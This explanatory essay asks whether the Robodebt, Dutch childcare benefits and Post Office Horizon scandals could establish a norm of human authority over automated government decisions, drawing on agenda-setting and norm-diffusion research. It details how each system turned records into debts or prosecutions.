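# Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Post Office Horizon: can administrative scandals establish a norm of human authority over automated decisions?

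## Focusing events, norms and human authority over automated decisions

Public bodies relying on automated systems wrongly accused large numbers of people of debt, fraud or theft in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the United Kingdom's Post Office Horizon scandal. All three became national scandals, and they raise the question of whether such failures can establish a lasting norm that people, rather than machines, hold final authority over serious decisions.

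Two lines of political science research are relevant to that question. Research on agenda setting covers how a harmful event brings a problem to lawmakers' attention and what they do about it over the next few years. Research on norms covers how an expectation about proper conduct arises, spreads between countries and is eventually taken for granted, a process that can take most of a century.

### Focusing events and policy windows

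The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of why some issues rise on the agenda of the United States Congress and others do not. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists already favor as remedies, and politics. The political stream consists of who is in power, what interest groups want and how elected officials read the public mood. When the three streams come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which change is possible.

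Some policy windows open gradually, such as when unemployment figures worsen, and others open because something terrible happens. Kingdon used "focusing event" to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes dropping symbols and personal experiences from the definition because neither happens at a definite time and place.

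Thomas Birkland's own definition, from 1997, is narrower. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, breaks it into four tests. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal a risk of future harm. The harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a definable area or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same moment. This last test matters because officials who learn of a failure before the public does have time to contain it.

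Birkland calls an event that passes these tests a *potential* focusing event. Nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will attract, so researchers have to measure its effects afterwards, as Birkland did over the following two years. Many disasters have little effect, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy windows tended to open after repeated experience of a problem rather than after a single shock. Whether Robodebt or Horizon was a focusing event therefore depends on what followed, however bad the harm was.

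The three scandals also fit the definition imperfectly. The harm was serious and fell on recognizable groups (welfare recipients, parents, people who ran post offices), but it built up case by case over years. In Kingdon's comparison of air and road travel, a plane crash pushes aviation up the agenda because it kills many people in one place at one time, whereas car accidents happen one by one and rarely have that effect, even though driving is more dangerous than flying. A wrongful debt notice is more like a car accident because it reaches one household, which may well assume that the mistake is its own.

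DeLeo and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with COVID-19, which was rare and harmful but neither sudden nor local, and which officials knew about before the public did. It still dominated Congress and the news. They therefore classify crises by how fast signs of harm accumulate and how long the effects last, and they allow that a crisis can move between categories. When cases mount quickly enough, people treat them as one event. A long crisis can also open several policy windows. On this account, a slow administrative failure could still become a focusing event once a court case, inquiry or news report brings the scattered cases together as a single story.

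A focusing event can lead to policy change in several steps, but the process can stall at any of them. The event draws attention to a problem, which puts it on the agenda, where officials consider what they might do. Sometimes they change policy, and in the best case they also learn why the failure happened and prevent the next one. DeLeo and colleagues credit the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska with ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the agenda but seldom lead to policy change.

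Learning is the hardest step to establish. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence of learning, because many laws only send more money through existing programs. They also distinguish instrumental learning, which concerns whether a policy tool works, from social learning, which concerns what the problem is. An agency that corrects a faulty debt formula has learned in the instrumental sense. A norm of human authority requires some social learning, such as asking whether a formula should create debts at all.

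Birkland has grown less confident that events lead to learning of either kind. According to the publisher's page for his 2006 book, *Lessons of Disaster*, governments "can and do learn". In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argued that many official post-disaster reports have little to do with real causes, and that officials produce them to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". By 2019 he was calling his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and "at best incomplete". That theory assumed that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer and so narrows the debate. Birkland now expects the debate to widen first, as advocates propose remedies they already favored, each with a matching account of the cause. The options narrow only later, as urgency fades and political limits take effect.

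Birkland's main example is September 11, 2001. The hijackers succeeded because they carried weapons past airport checkpoints and broke into cockpits. Congress addressed both weaknesses, but the most immediate legislative result was the USA Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal-justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. Congress enacted it long before the official commission on the attacks began work. The government also moved the federal emergency-management agency into a new security department, although the emergency response on the day had gone reasonably well. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that this move left the country worse prepared for natural disasters. So an event can lead to very large reforms even when policymakers learn the wrong lesson from it.

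After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and school security funding, which were among the few measures it could realistically legislate.

A scandal over automated decisions can also be read in many ways. It might be blamed on bad software, a harsh statute, dishonest managers, timid courts, or the absence of a person with the power to stop the automated system. Only the last reading points toward a norm of human authority. A government could act on any of the others and fix real faults without addressing who has authority over the decisions. For Birkland, events can still break deadlocks and speed up trends already under way, but they need what Kingdon called an accompaniment: ideas and pressure that existed beforehand.

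### How a norm starts and spreads

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, and people who break it have to justify themselves or face blame. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), gives the most widely used account of how norms between states develop. It distinguishes norms from other rules by their "oughtness", meaning that people who follow a norm think they are doing the right thing.

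This makes a norm different from a law, which a legislature or court lays down and which can stay in force for years without anyone feeling ashamed to ignore it. A norm can also run ahead of the law. Votes for women, for example, had begun to spread rapidly from country to country before international rules or organizations had taken up the cause. A norm is also different from a habit. Suppose a benefits office has a clerk sign every letter because its old printing system requires a signature. When the office buys a new system, the signatures stop and nobody minds. If people complained that an unsigned demand for money was improper, and the office felt it had to reply, there would be a norm.

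Researchers also detect norms by looking for that need to reply. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea in the 1990s but took trouble to explain why it had to. It would not have needed to do so without an emerging norm against mines. They treat a norm's existence as separate from behavior so that researchers can ask whether the norm affects behavior.

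"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" describes a norm life cycle of three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. In the first, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that something people take for granted is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross, and worked for the treaty that protects medics and the wounded in war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, and much of their skill is in choosing words. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed the practice "female genital mutilation" and presented it as violence against women.

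If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the cascade begins. Governments then adopt it quickly, often without domestic pressure, because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate by other states and their own citizens, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Other states and campaign groups encourage adoption through praise, criticism and monitoring. In the internalization stage, people comply without thinking about it. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Much of this internalization comes from professional training, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first.

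Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm. Women's suffrage campaigns began in the United States with the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, but it was 1930 before twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, had adopted women's suffrage. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December. It also matters which states adopt a norm. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country with none to give up. The norm spread even though the United States did not join the treaty.

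The one-third figure is a pattern seen in a few cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens or can predict when it will. The figure still gives a sense of scale, since a third of the United Nations' 193 members is about 64 countries and the scandals happened in three. At most, Robodebt, the Dutch affair and Horizon could have begun the emergence stage, and many emerging norms never get further. The theory also concerns states, whereas a norm about benefit decisions would first have to take hold among ministries, courts and software contractors at home. That is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because many international norms, including suffrage, began as domestic demands.

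Some features of a norm may help it succeed. Finnemore and Sikkink report the view that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones. They also report an argument by Sikkink and Margaret Keck that norms spread well when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. Norms of equal legal opportunity also do well. This might explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, with many of the same organizers, did not. However, Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others and that the taboo must have some other explanation.

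If Keck and Sikkink are right, a norm of human authority over automated decisions has mixed prospects. The victims of the three scandals were innocent, and many were vulnerable. But the causal chain from computer code to a ruined household is long, and the harm is usually financial or reputational before it is physical. The demand that "a human should be in charge" can also mean several quite different things.

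### Four forms of human authority

The human-authority norm is the expectation that an accountable person makes, or can reverse, any decision with serious effects on someone. It concerns automated decision-making (ADM), which is the use of software to make or largely determine an official decision. The software can range from fixed rules to machine learning. The definition of the norm leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as a hypothetical case shows.

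Anna cleans offices part-time and receives a rent allowance. Software at the benefits agency compares her tax record with the income she declared and calculates that she owes 3,800 euros.

The agency might require a person to decide before any debt exists. A caseworker then opens Anna's file, treats the 3,800 euros as one piece of evidence, perhaps phones her employer, and decides whether she owes the money.

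Alternatively, under human review, the software sets the debt and a person checks it, either before it takes effect or after a complaint. The reviewer starts from an existing figure and looks for something wrong with it, instead of working out what Anna owes. The reviewer may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Review does little for Anna unless the reviewer can change the result. Human override is a person's legal and practical power to replace an automated result. A single line in a regulation may be enough to grant the legal power. To have the practical power, the reviewer needs access to Anna's payslips, enough time to read them, a computer system that accepts a corrected figure, and a manager who does not count corrections as poor performance.

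Finally, a person might have to answer for the result. If the debt turns out to be false, an identifiable official or minister has to explain how it happened and bear the consequences, even if they never saw Anna's file.

An agency can meet one of these demands and fail the rest. A caseworker may formally decide every case but accept every figure on the screen without checking it. A minister may accept responsibility in parliament for a system that no official had the power to correct. A reviewer may have full power to override decisions but hear only from people who complain, and some people may be too frightened or too busy to do so. So when a government promises to keep "a human in the loop" after a scandal, it matters which of the four demands it means.

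European law already contained a partial answer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on their explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

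Article 22 protects Anna less than it first appears to. A benefits agency usually acts under a statute, and where a statute authorizes the automated decision, the article requires only "suitable measures" and does not list human intervention among them. It also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can argue that a decision falls outside it if a clerk clicked to approve it. Finally, the article does not name a person who must answer for the result.

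The wording is also in dispute. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom has replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed to turn the right into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text among member-state governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their common position on the data protection amendments in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A right and a list of permissions can lead to the same result in Anna's case, but they differ over who has to justify themselves, and on Finnemore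 and Sikkink's account, a norm is visible in the justifications people give.

### Six signs that a norm has started

Since a new statute need not reflect any learning, and since a government can comply with a rule for reasons that have nothing to do with right and wrong, no single development proves that a norm exists. Six signs, in rising order, would make the case stronger:

1. Attention. Newspapers, parliaments and courts treat the lack of human authority as a problem. This costs little and can fade within months.
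2. Redress for victims. The government cancels debts, quashes convictions or pays compensation. It thereby admits a past wrong, but it does not bind itself in future cases.
3. General rules. Legislators or regulators require human authority in decisions beyond the program that failed, and they say which of the four forms they mean.
4. Compliance when it is costly. An agency with a growing backlog, and with software that could clear it overnight, keeps paying people to decide.
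5. Violators who feel bound to justify themselves. An agency that automates a serious decision explains why its case is an exception, instead of presenting the lack of a human as a mere efficiency.
6. Sanctions. Courts, voters, employers or other governments impose a real penalty on those who break the expectation, even when the automated result happened to be correct.

The signs are ordered by strength, and events need not follow that order. The American explanations about land mines in Korea, for instance, came from a state that was not complying at all. Explanations can also be easy to give, so they count for more when the violator also gives something up, such as some of the system's scope or speed. The last sign requires a correct result because penalties for a wrong debt may show only that people object to wrong debts, as they did long before computers. Anna's case would test the norm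 properly if she did owe the 3,800 euros and people still thought the agency had wronged her by not having a person make the decision.

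## How three systems turned records into debts and prosecutions

The software did a different job in each scandal. In Robodebt it calculated debts and sent out the notices. In the Dutch affair it picked out parents for officials to check, and the officials cut off their benefits. Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches, and Post Office staff treated any gap in those accounts as missing cash. In all three, people had to disprove the figures held against them.

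### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

People on unemployment or student benefits in Australia report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the country's welfare program, which reduces their payment if they earned more than a set amount. The law bases payments on actual fortnightly income so that someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help in those weeks, whatever they earned earlier in the year.

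Each year, employers tell the Australian Taxation Office how much they paid each worker and between which dates, which can be as loose as the start and end of the financial year. Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, wrote in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, had matched its own records against these reports since 2004. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during Glenn's investigation, so his conclusion that the debts were accurate carries little weight. His account of how the system worked is still useful.

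"Robodebt" is a nickname for what was then a new way of acting on mismatches between the two sets of records. It ran in successive versions from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, for which Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, lists four official names. The best known is the Online Compliance Intervention, which moved the process onto a website in 2016.

Under income averaging, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes it, DHS took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office and divided it evenly among the fortnights. It compared each share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was larger, DHS inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to rebut the inference. If they failed to, it demanded repayment of the benefit they would not have received on the higher income.

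A simplified example shows how averaging can turn two accurate records into a debt. Ben works in a warehouse for 10 fortnights, earning $1,300 a fortnight (all Robodebt figures here are in Australian dollars), and then the job ends. He spends the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefit, earns nothing, and reports no income. The real rules were more complicated, but suppose he can earn $150 a fortnight before his benefit falls, and that it then falls by 60 cents for each extra dollar.

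- Ben's income for the year is 10 × $1,300 = $13,000.
- Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight.
- $500 is $350 above the $150 free area.
- His benefit should apparently have been 0.60 × $350 = $210 lower each fortnight.
- Over his 16 fortnights on benefit, the "overpayment" is 16 × $210 = $3,360.

Ben owes nothing. Tax office records show that he earned $13,000 and Centrelink records show that he earned nothing, and both are right because he wasn't on benefit while he was earning. The calculation assigned $8,000 of his wages to months when he earned nothing. DHS also added a 10 percent penalty to many of these debts, which would bring the demand to $3,696.

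Averaging gives the right result when the wage is steady and the dates are correct. If Ben's employer had reported the exact dates of his job, the same arithmetic would have put $1,300 into each fortnight he worked and nothing into the rest. DHS often did average over the period the employer had reported, rather than over the whole year. The results were wrong when that period was wrong or when pay varied within it. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in every holiday, and whose employer reports one unbroken job from the first day to the last.

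A woman whom Glenn calls Ms H had an experience similar to Ben's. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefit. The tax record showed her working there for the full financial year, so the system averaged her pay across all of it, and DHS billed her $5,874.53. DHS later reduced the debt to zero.

Averaging can also produce a debt that is too small. Glenn asked DHS how many debts it expected to overstate and how many to understate. DHS had never done the modeling, so it was sending out demands without knowing the method's error rate.

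In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court declared these debts invalid where four conditions held: the person's benefit depended on fortnightly income; the government assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported; it calculated the fortnightly figure by averaging; and it relied solely on tax office data, without evidence of steady pay or anything else to support the assumption. The declaration does not rule out averaging where there is evidence that someone earned the same amount every fortnight.

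### What DHS took out of the process

DHS had used averaging before Robodebt, but its guidelines allowed it only after officers had tried "every possible means" of finding out the actual income. Under the old process, data matching identified roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. DHS ranked them by risk, and compliance officers investigated the top 20,000 or so.

Glenn describes how an officer handled one of these files. The officer contacted the person if necessary and, where there seemed to be an overpayment, sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other documents. If those did not settle the matter, the officer used statutory powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* also records this step. The officer then entered the fortnightly figures into a calculator to work out whether there was a debt. The penalty required a separate judgment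 about whether the person had withheld information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income.

An officer could also clear up mismatches that meant nothing. If someone had told Centrelink that they worked at "Maccas" and the tax record gave the company's name, an officer could see that both referred to the same job. The online system sometimes treated them as two jobs and counted the wages twice.

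The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, identified five main departures from this practice in its overview, which appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). DHS now treated the annual tax figure as its main evidence, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The recipient, rather than an officer, had to find any evidence that contradicted it. Averaging became the default unless DHS had received and accepted better information. DHS moved the process online to keep its staff out of it as far as possible. Reviews, which had previously covered one year at a time, now went back about five years.

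DHS changed the rules before software took over most of the calculating. From July 2015, in what DHS called an interim process, officers handled 100,000 cases by hand under the new approach. They no longer asked employers for records, and when a recipient didn't answer, they averaged the tax data themselves. The online system opened in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases and went to full scale that September.

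According to Glenn, DHS planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old annual number. The Royal Commission counted 20,000 notifications a week from September 2016, as many as the department's old reviews in a whole year. The new cases were also weaker on average, because officers had always taken the highest-risk files first and Robodebt extended reviews to the lower-risk files they had left.

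The scheme was designed this way largely to save money. The government expected its package of welfare integrity measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Because officers were expensive, the scheme could reach those savings only if they handled few of the files.

### What reached the recipient

DHS first sent a letter to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. The letter gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. Until January 20, 2017, it did not include a telephone number for the compliance team. The Royal Commission found that DHS employees had left the number out to force people to respond online.

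Many recipients never saw the letter. The debts went back years, and people had moved house or stopped checking an account they no longer needed. DHS had reason to expect this, because only about 40 percent of the people in its 2015 pilot had contacted it after the first letter. If someone did not respond to the letter or the reminder, the system averaged their income and issued a debt notice. Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that the scheme's designers interpreted silence as acceptance.

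People who did respond could also end up with a debt based on averaged income. The screen showed an annual income figure, which was often correct, and many people confirmed it without knowing that they were agreeing to have it averaged. Mr S, a casual security guard who told the Ombudsman that he had claimed benefit only when he had no work, confirmed his figure on October 22, 2016. The next day he received a letter with a debt of $3,777.43, which DHS reduced to zero after he gave more detail. Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, describes a page of legalistic text where clicking "Next" counted as admitting the debt and agreeing to a repayment plan.

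To contest the debt, a person had to enter their earnings for each fortnight, which in practice meant finding payslips up to six years old. DHS's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Ms H asked whether Centrelink could contact her former employer and was told this was her responsibility. DHS had stopped using its legal power to demand the records, although it still had that power and she did not.

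The debt notice did not explain how DHS had calculated the sum. DHS deducted the money from the payments of people who were still on benefits. Others had to enter a repayment arrangement, and the government could take their tax refunds or pass their debts to private collectors. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms G told DHS that she received her notice a few days before giving birth. She began dealing with it five weeks later, after her baby had been ill in hospital, and by then the system had automatically referred the debt to a collection agency.

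The debts usually shrank once officers looked at payslips or other evidence. Ms G's fell from $2,914.20 to $610.07, and Ms B's from $1,441.64 to $267.51. Ms C, who had studied and worked several casual jobs, received a bill for $4,386.09. She wrote to the minister that the stress had cost her a job and that she was having suicidal thoughts. Two weeks later DHS cut her debt to $507.55. All three had complained to the Ombudsman, so the size of the typical error can't be inferred from their cases. But the cases show that a single demand could combine a real debt with a false one, which made it much harder for the recipient to know what to dispute.

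Moynihan reports that people took out loans, ran up credit cards or sold their cars to pay the debts. Many of those who wrote to the Federal Court in the class action described their shame when officials treated them as welfare cheats. A mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she said he did not owe.

### How many people Robodebt affected

Published counts range from about 99,000 to 648,000 people, mostly because they cover different groups. The lowest is an early count from January 27, 2017, when DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

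According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion across the whole scheme from about 433,000 people based on averaging, an average of about $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The class action covered more people because it also included those whose debts had other origins. The court's figures fit together as follows (the 52,000 is calculated by subtracting 381,000 from 433,000).

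| Members of the class action | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Averaged debt, and the government recovered some or all of it | 381,000 |
| Averaged debt, and the government recovered nothing | 52,000 |
| Government recovered more than the person really owed | 13,000 |
| Debt calculated from payslips, bank statements or similar evidence, without averaging | 202,000 |
| Total | 648,000 |

The 202,000 people in the fourth group received nothing from the settlement. They had received the same letters and used the same website, but they had provided evidence, and DHS had calculated their debts from it. Murphy thought their claims were weak. They are among the closest real counterparts to Anna in the previous section's test, since many of them probably owed what DHS said they owed and had little legal ground for complaint.

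Australia's Prime Minister spoke of "more than 500,000 victims" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That is more than the number of people with averaged debts but less than the number in the class, so it presumably includes some people whose debts did not depend on averaging.

The sums vary for similar reasons. The Royal Commission put the refunds at $746 million and the canceled debts at $1.751 billion, slightly below the court's figures. The canceled total includes the refunds. The government also agreed to pay $112 million in compensation and legal costs. Most of the "$1.8 billion settlement" that Moynihan refers to is canceled debt, including money that people had never paid. After a court approved a further settlement in June 2026, the total cost to the government passed $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's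 largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The figure of about 125,000 people in AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* refers to those in line for new compensation and does not revise the earlier counts.

### The Dutch affair: a risk score, then people

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of what working parents pay for childcare, with a larger share for those on lower incomes. The Tax Administration, which ran it, paid the money in advance and set the final amount after the year ended, so parents often had to pay some back even when nobody had done anything wrong.

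Public discussion of the Dutch affair tends to merge four things into "the algorithm": a self-learning risk model, the use of nationality data, the way officials handled suspicious files, and a rule on how much to recover. Only the risk model used machine learning.

The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. It derived its risk factors from past files that officials had sorted into good and bad, and it adjusted those factors without a programmer rewriting the rules. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but they could not see what had gone into a score or why it was high, so they did not know what was supposedly wrong with a file. In 2022 the state secretary for finance acknowledged that people on low incomes, single people and people with a foreign nationality had been more likely to be selected.

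In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the Tax Administration's handling of nationality had violated privacy law in three ways. It had kept records of applicants' second nationalities when it no longer needed them. It had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator in the risk model. And its staff had used nationality when they searched for organized fraud, which they could do with an ordinary database query. Removing nationality from the model would have addressed only the second violation.

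Many of the worst cases came from investigations that people had started. After a highly publicized fraud involving Bulgarian migrants, the Tax Administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find childminding agencies that helped parents cheat. When the team suspected an agency, officials could treat its customers as suspects too. They stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents without assessing them individually or explaining why. Parents then had to send in contracts, invoices and bank records, often without learning which document was missing. Some officials made racist remarks in internal emails and meeting minutes that later became public.

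How much the software decided by itself is still disputed. According to some accounts, it stopped allowances automatically over an unticked box or a missing signature. The Tax Administration maintained that no allowance was stopped without a person checking first. Officially, the risk model was an aid to the officials who made the decisions, but they seldom questioned it. One official who wrote a critical internal memo was told to stay out of policy.

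The size of the debts came from what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach, not from machine learning. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance for the year. For example, a mother's childcare might cost €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,000 and she had to pay €2,000. If she could prove only €1,500 of her share, a proportionate rule might take back about €420, because the missing €500 is one twenty-fourth of the total cost. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owed the full €10,000.

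The Tax Administration read the law as requiring this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. The statute had no general hardship clause allowing officials to make exceptions. A parent who had made a small mistake could therefore owe tens of thousands of euros over several years, and a fraud finding could bring a fine of up to 100 percent on top. If officials decided that the mistake was deliberate or grossly negligent, the Tax Administration refused a payment plan suited to the family's income. Some families lost their savings or their homes, and some saw their children taken into care, although it is hard to establish how often the debts caused this.

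The Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters, the figure usually given for the affair. The redress scheme has since recognized more than 40,000 parents, because it also compensates people who were harmed by the harsh recovery rule but not accused of fraud. Neither figure is a count of parents selected by the risk model, and a parent could be ruined without the model playing any part. Sources that include the recovery rule date the affair from 2005 to 2019, while those that include only the antifraud campaign date it from 2012 to 2018.

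### Horizon: a shortfall on the screen

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. ICL, a computer company that Japan's Fujitsu owned and later absorbed, built it. It most affected sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run branches under contract, often alongside a village shop.

When a customer bought stamps, collected a pension or deposited cash, someone at the counter entered the transaction into Horizon. From these entries, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count came to £3,000 less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall of £3,000.

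A shortfall can arise because someone stole money, gave a customer too much change or typed a wrong amount. Horizon could also create one by recording a transaction twice or losing it, which made its figure for the expected cash wrong. The missing money had then never existed. In 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, a sub-postmaster moved £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch. The screen did not clear after the first entry, and repeated key presses recorded the transfer again. The system showed £32,000 arriving, which left the branch £24,000 short on paper. Fujitsu then found more than 100 other instances of the same fault. An earlier fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, stopped terminals in the same branch from sharing their records, so staff could enter a transfer twice without knowing it.

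Fujitsu staff could also add or change a branch's transactions from outside the branch, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied this for years. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. He also found that both it and its 2010 replacement had contained faults that could create false shortfalls.

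Faulty accounts became debts because of how the Post Office read its contracts. The standard contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office acted as though they were liable for any shortfall unless they could show they were not at fault. Fraser rejected that reading in March 2019. Until then, sub-postmasters had to trace errors in a system whose full records only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine.

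Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. At the end of an accounting period, the sub-postmaster could pay in the missing sum or accept it as a debt to settle with the Post Office centrally. Calling the helpline did not reliably lead to an investigation. When Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for a shortfall of about £2,000, the shortfall doubled.

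A sub-postmaster who had taken no money but could not pay the shortfall might sign accounts stating that the cash was there. Signing let them open the branch the next morning, and they hoped the error would correct itself. But knowingly signing wrong accounts exposed them to a charge of false accounting. When Post Office auditors counted the cash, they found both a shortfall and a signature that seemed to conceal it.

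In England and Wales, where private organizations can bring criminal prosecutions, the Post Office could then take the case to court itself. Although it was the alleged victim, its own investigators and lawyers investigated the crime, decided on the charge and conducted the prosecution. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors brought the cases. The Post Office's lawyers often charged theft and offered to drop it if the defendant pleaded guilty to false accounting, which carried less risk of prison. Hamilton, whom the Post Office had accused of stealing £36,000, accepted such a deal and pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to trial. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

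The prosecution formally had to prove that money was missing, but in many trials its main evidence was Horizon's figures. Under the presumption of computer reliability, the courts took these to be correct unless something suggested otherwise. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults and had in effect left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. The court quashed 39 convictions in that judgment.

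As with Robodebt, the numbers cover different groups. The 39 were the successful appellants in one judgment. The 555 claimants in the civil case before Fraser, which the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, included some of the 39 and many people who had no conviction. The Post Office obtained about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and counts of more than 900 include convictions obtained by other prosecutors. In July 2025 the public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, put the total across the United Kingdom at roughly 1,000 convictions, with another 50 to 60 people prosecuted but not convicted. Williams estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. Most had never been to court, but had repaid shortfalls from their own money or lost their branches. The inquiry heard evidence that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

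### What software decided and what people decided

In the table, a decision counts as the software's if it normally took effect before any official had looked at the individual case.

| | What software decided | What people decided | What the accused person had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (online version) | Averaged income for each fortnight; whether there was a debt, and how much; until early 2017, usually whether to add the penalty; when to send notices | Ministers and senior officials adopted the scheme and stopped the checks with employers; compliance officers handled files that the system could not process and some disputes | What they had earned in each fortnight, up to six years earlier |
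| Dutch childcare benefits affair | A risk score, and so which applications went to officials; how often it also stopped payments is in dispute | Which childminding agencies to investigate; whether to stop an allowance; whether the documents were good enough; whether to allege intent; the policy of recovering the full amount | That they had paid their entire share of the costs and that their paperwork was complete |
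| Post Office Horizon | How much cash and stock the branch should have, and so the size of any shortfall | Whether to demand repayment, suspend the sub-postmaster or end the contract; whether to prosecute, on what charge, and what plea to accept; in court, whether to convict | That the shortfall was not their fault, usually without access to the full records |

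## How the harm became public and why it took years

Each accused person saw only their own demand and could not easily find out that thousands of others had received similar ones. Officials could see more because they received the complaints, appeals and legal advice. In all three countries, some officials knew of serious problems years before the public did.

### Australia: a legal warning in 2014, a retreat in 2019

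In December 2014, before Robodebt began, in-house government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, according to Justice Emilios Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). According to the Royal Commission, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials told ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need a change in the law. By March 3 they had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary.

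Compliance officers raised problems with their managers in early 2016, and some informed the media, according to Moynihan. The story became national news that December, three months after the online system began operating at full scale. Newspapers and social media carried many accounts from people whose debts were plainly wrong, some of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, the umbrella body for welfare charities, wrote to the minister about the errors and asked the government to suspend the scheme. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, took his constituents' complaints to ministers and the Ombudsman. Volunteers collected victims' accounts online under the name #NotMyDebt.

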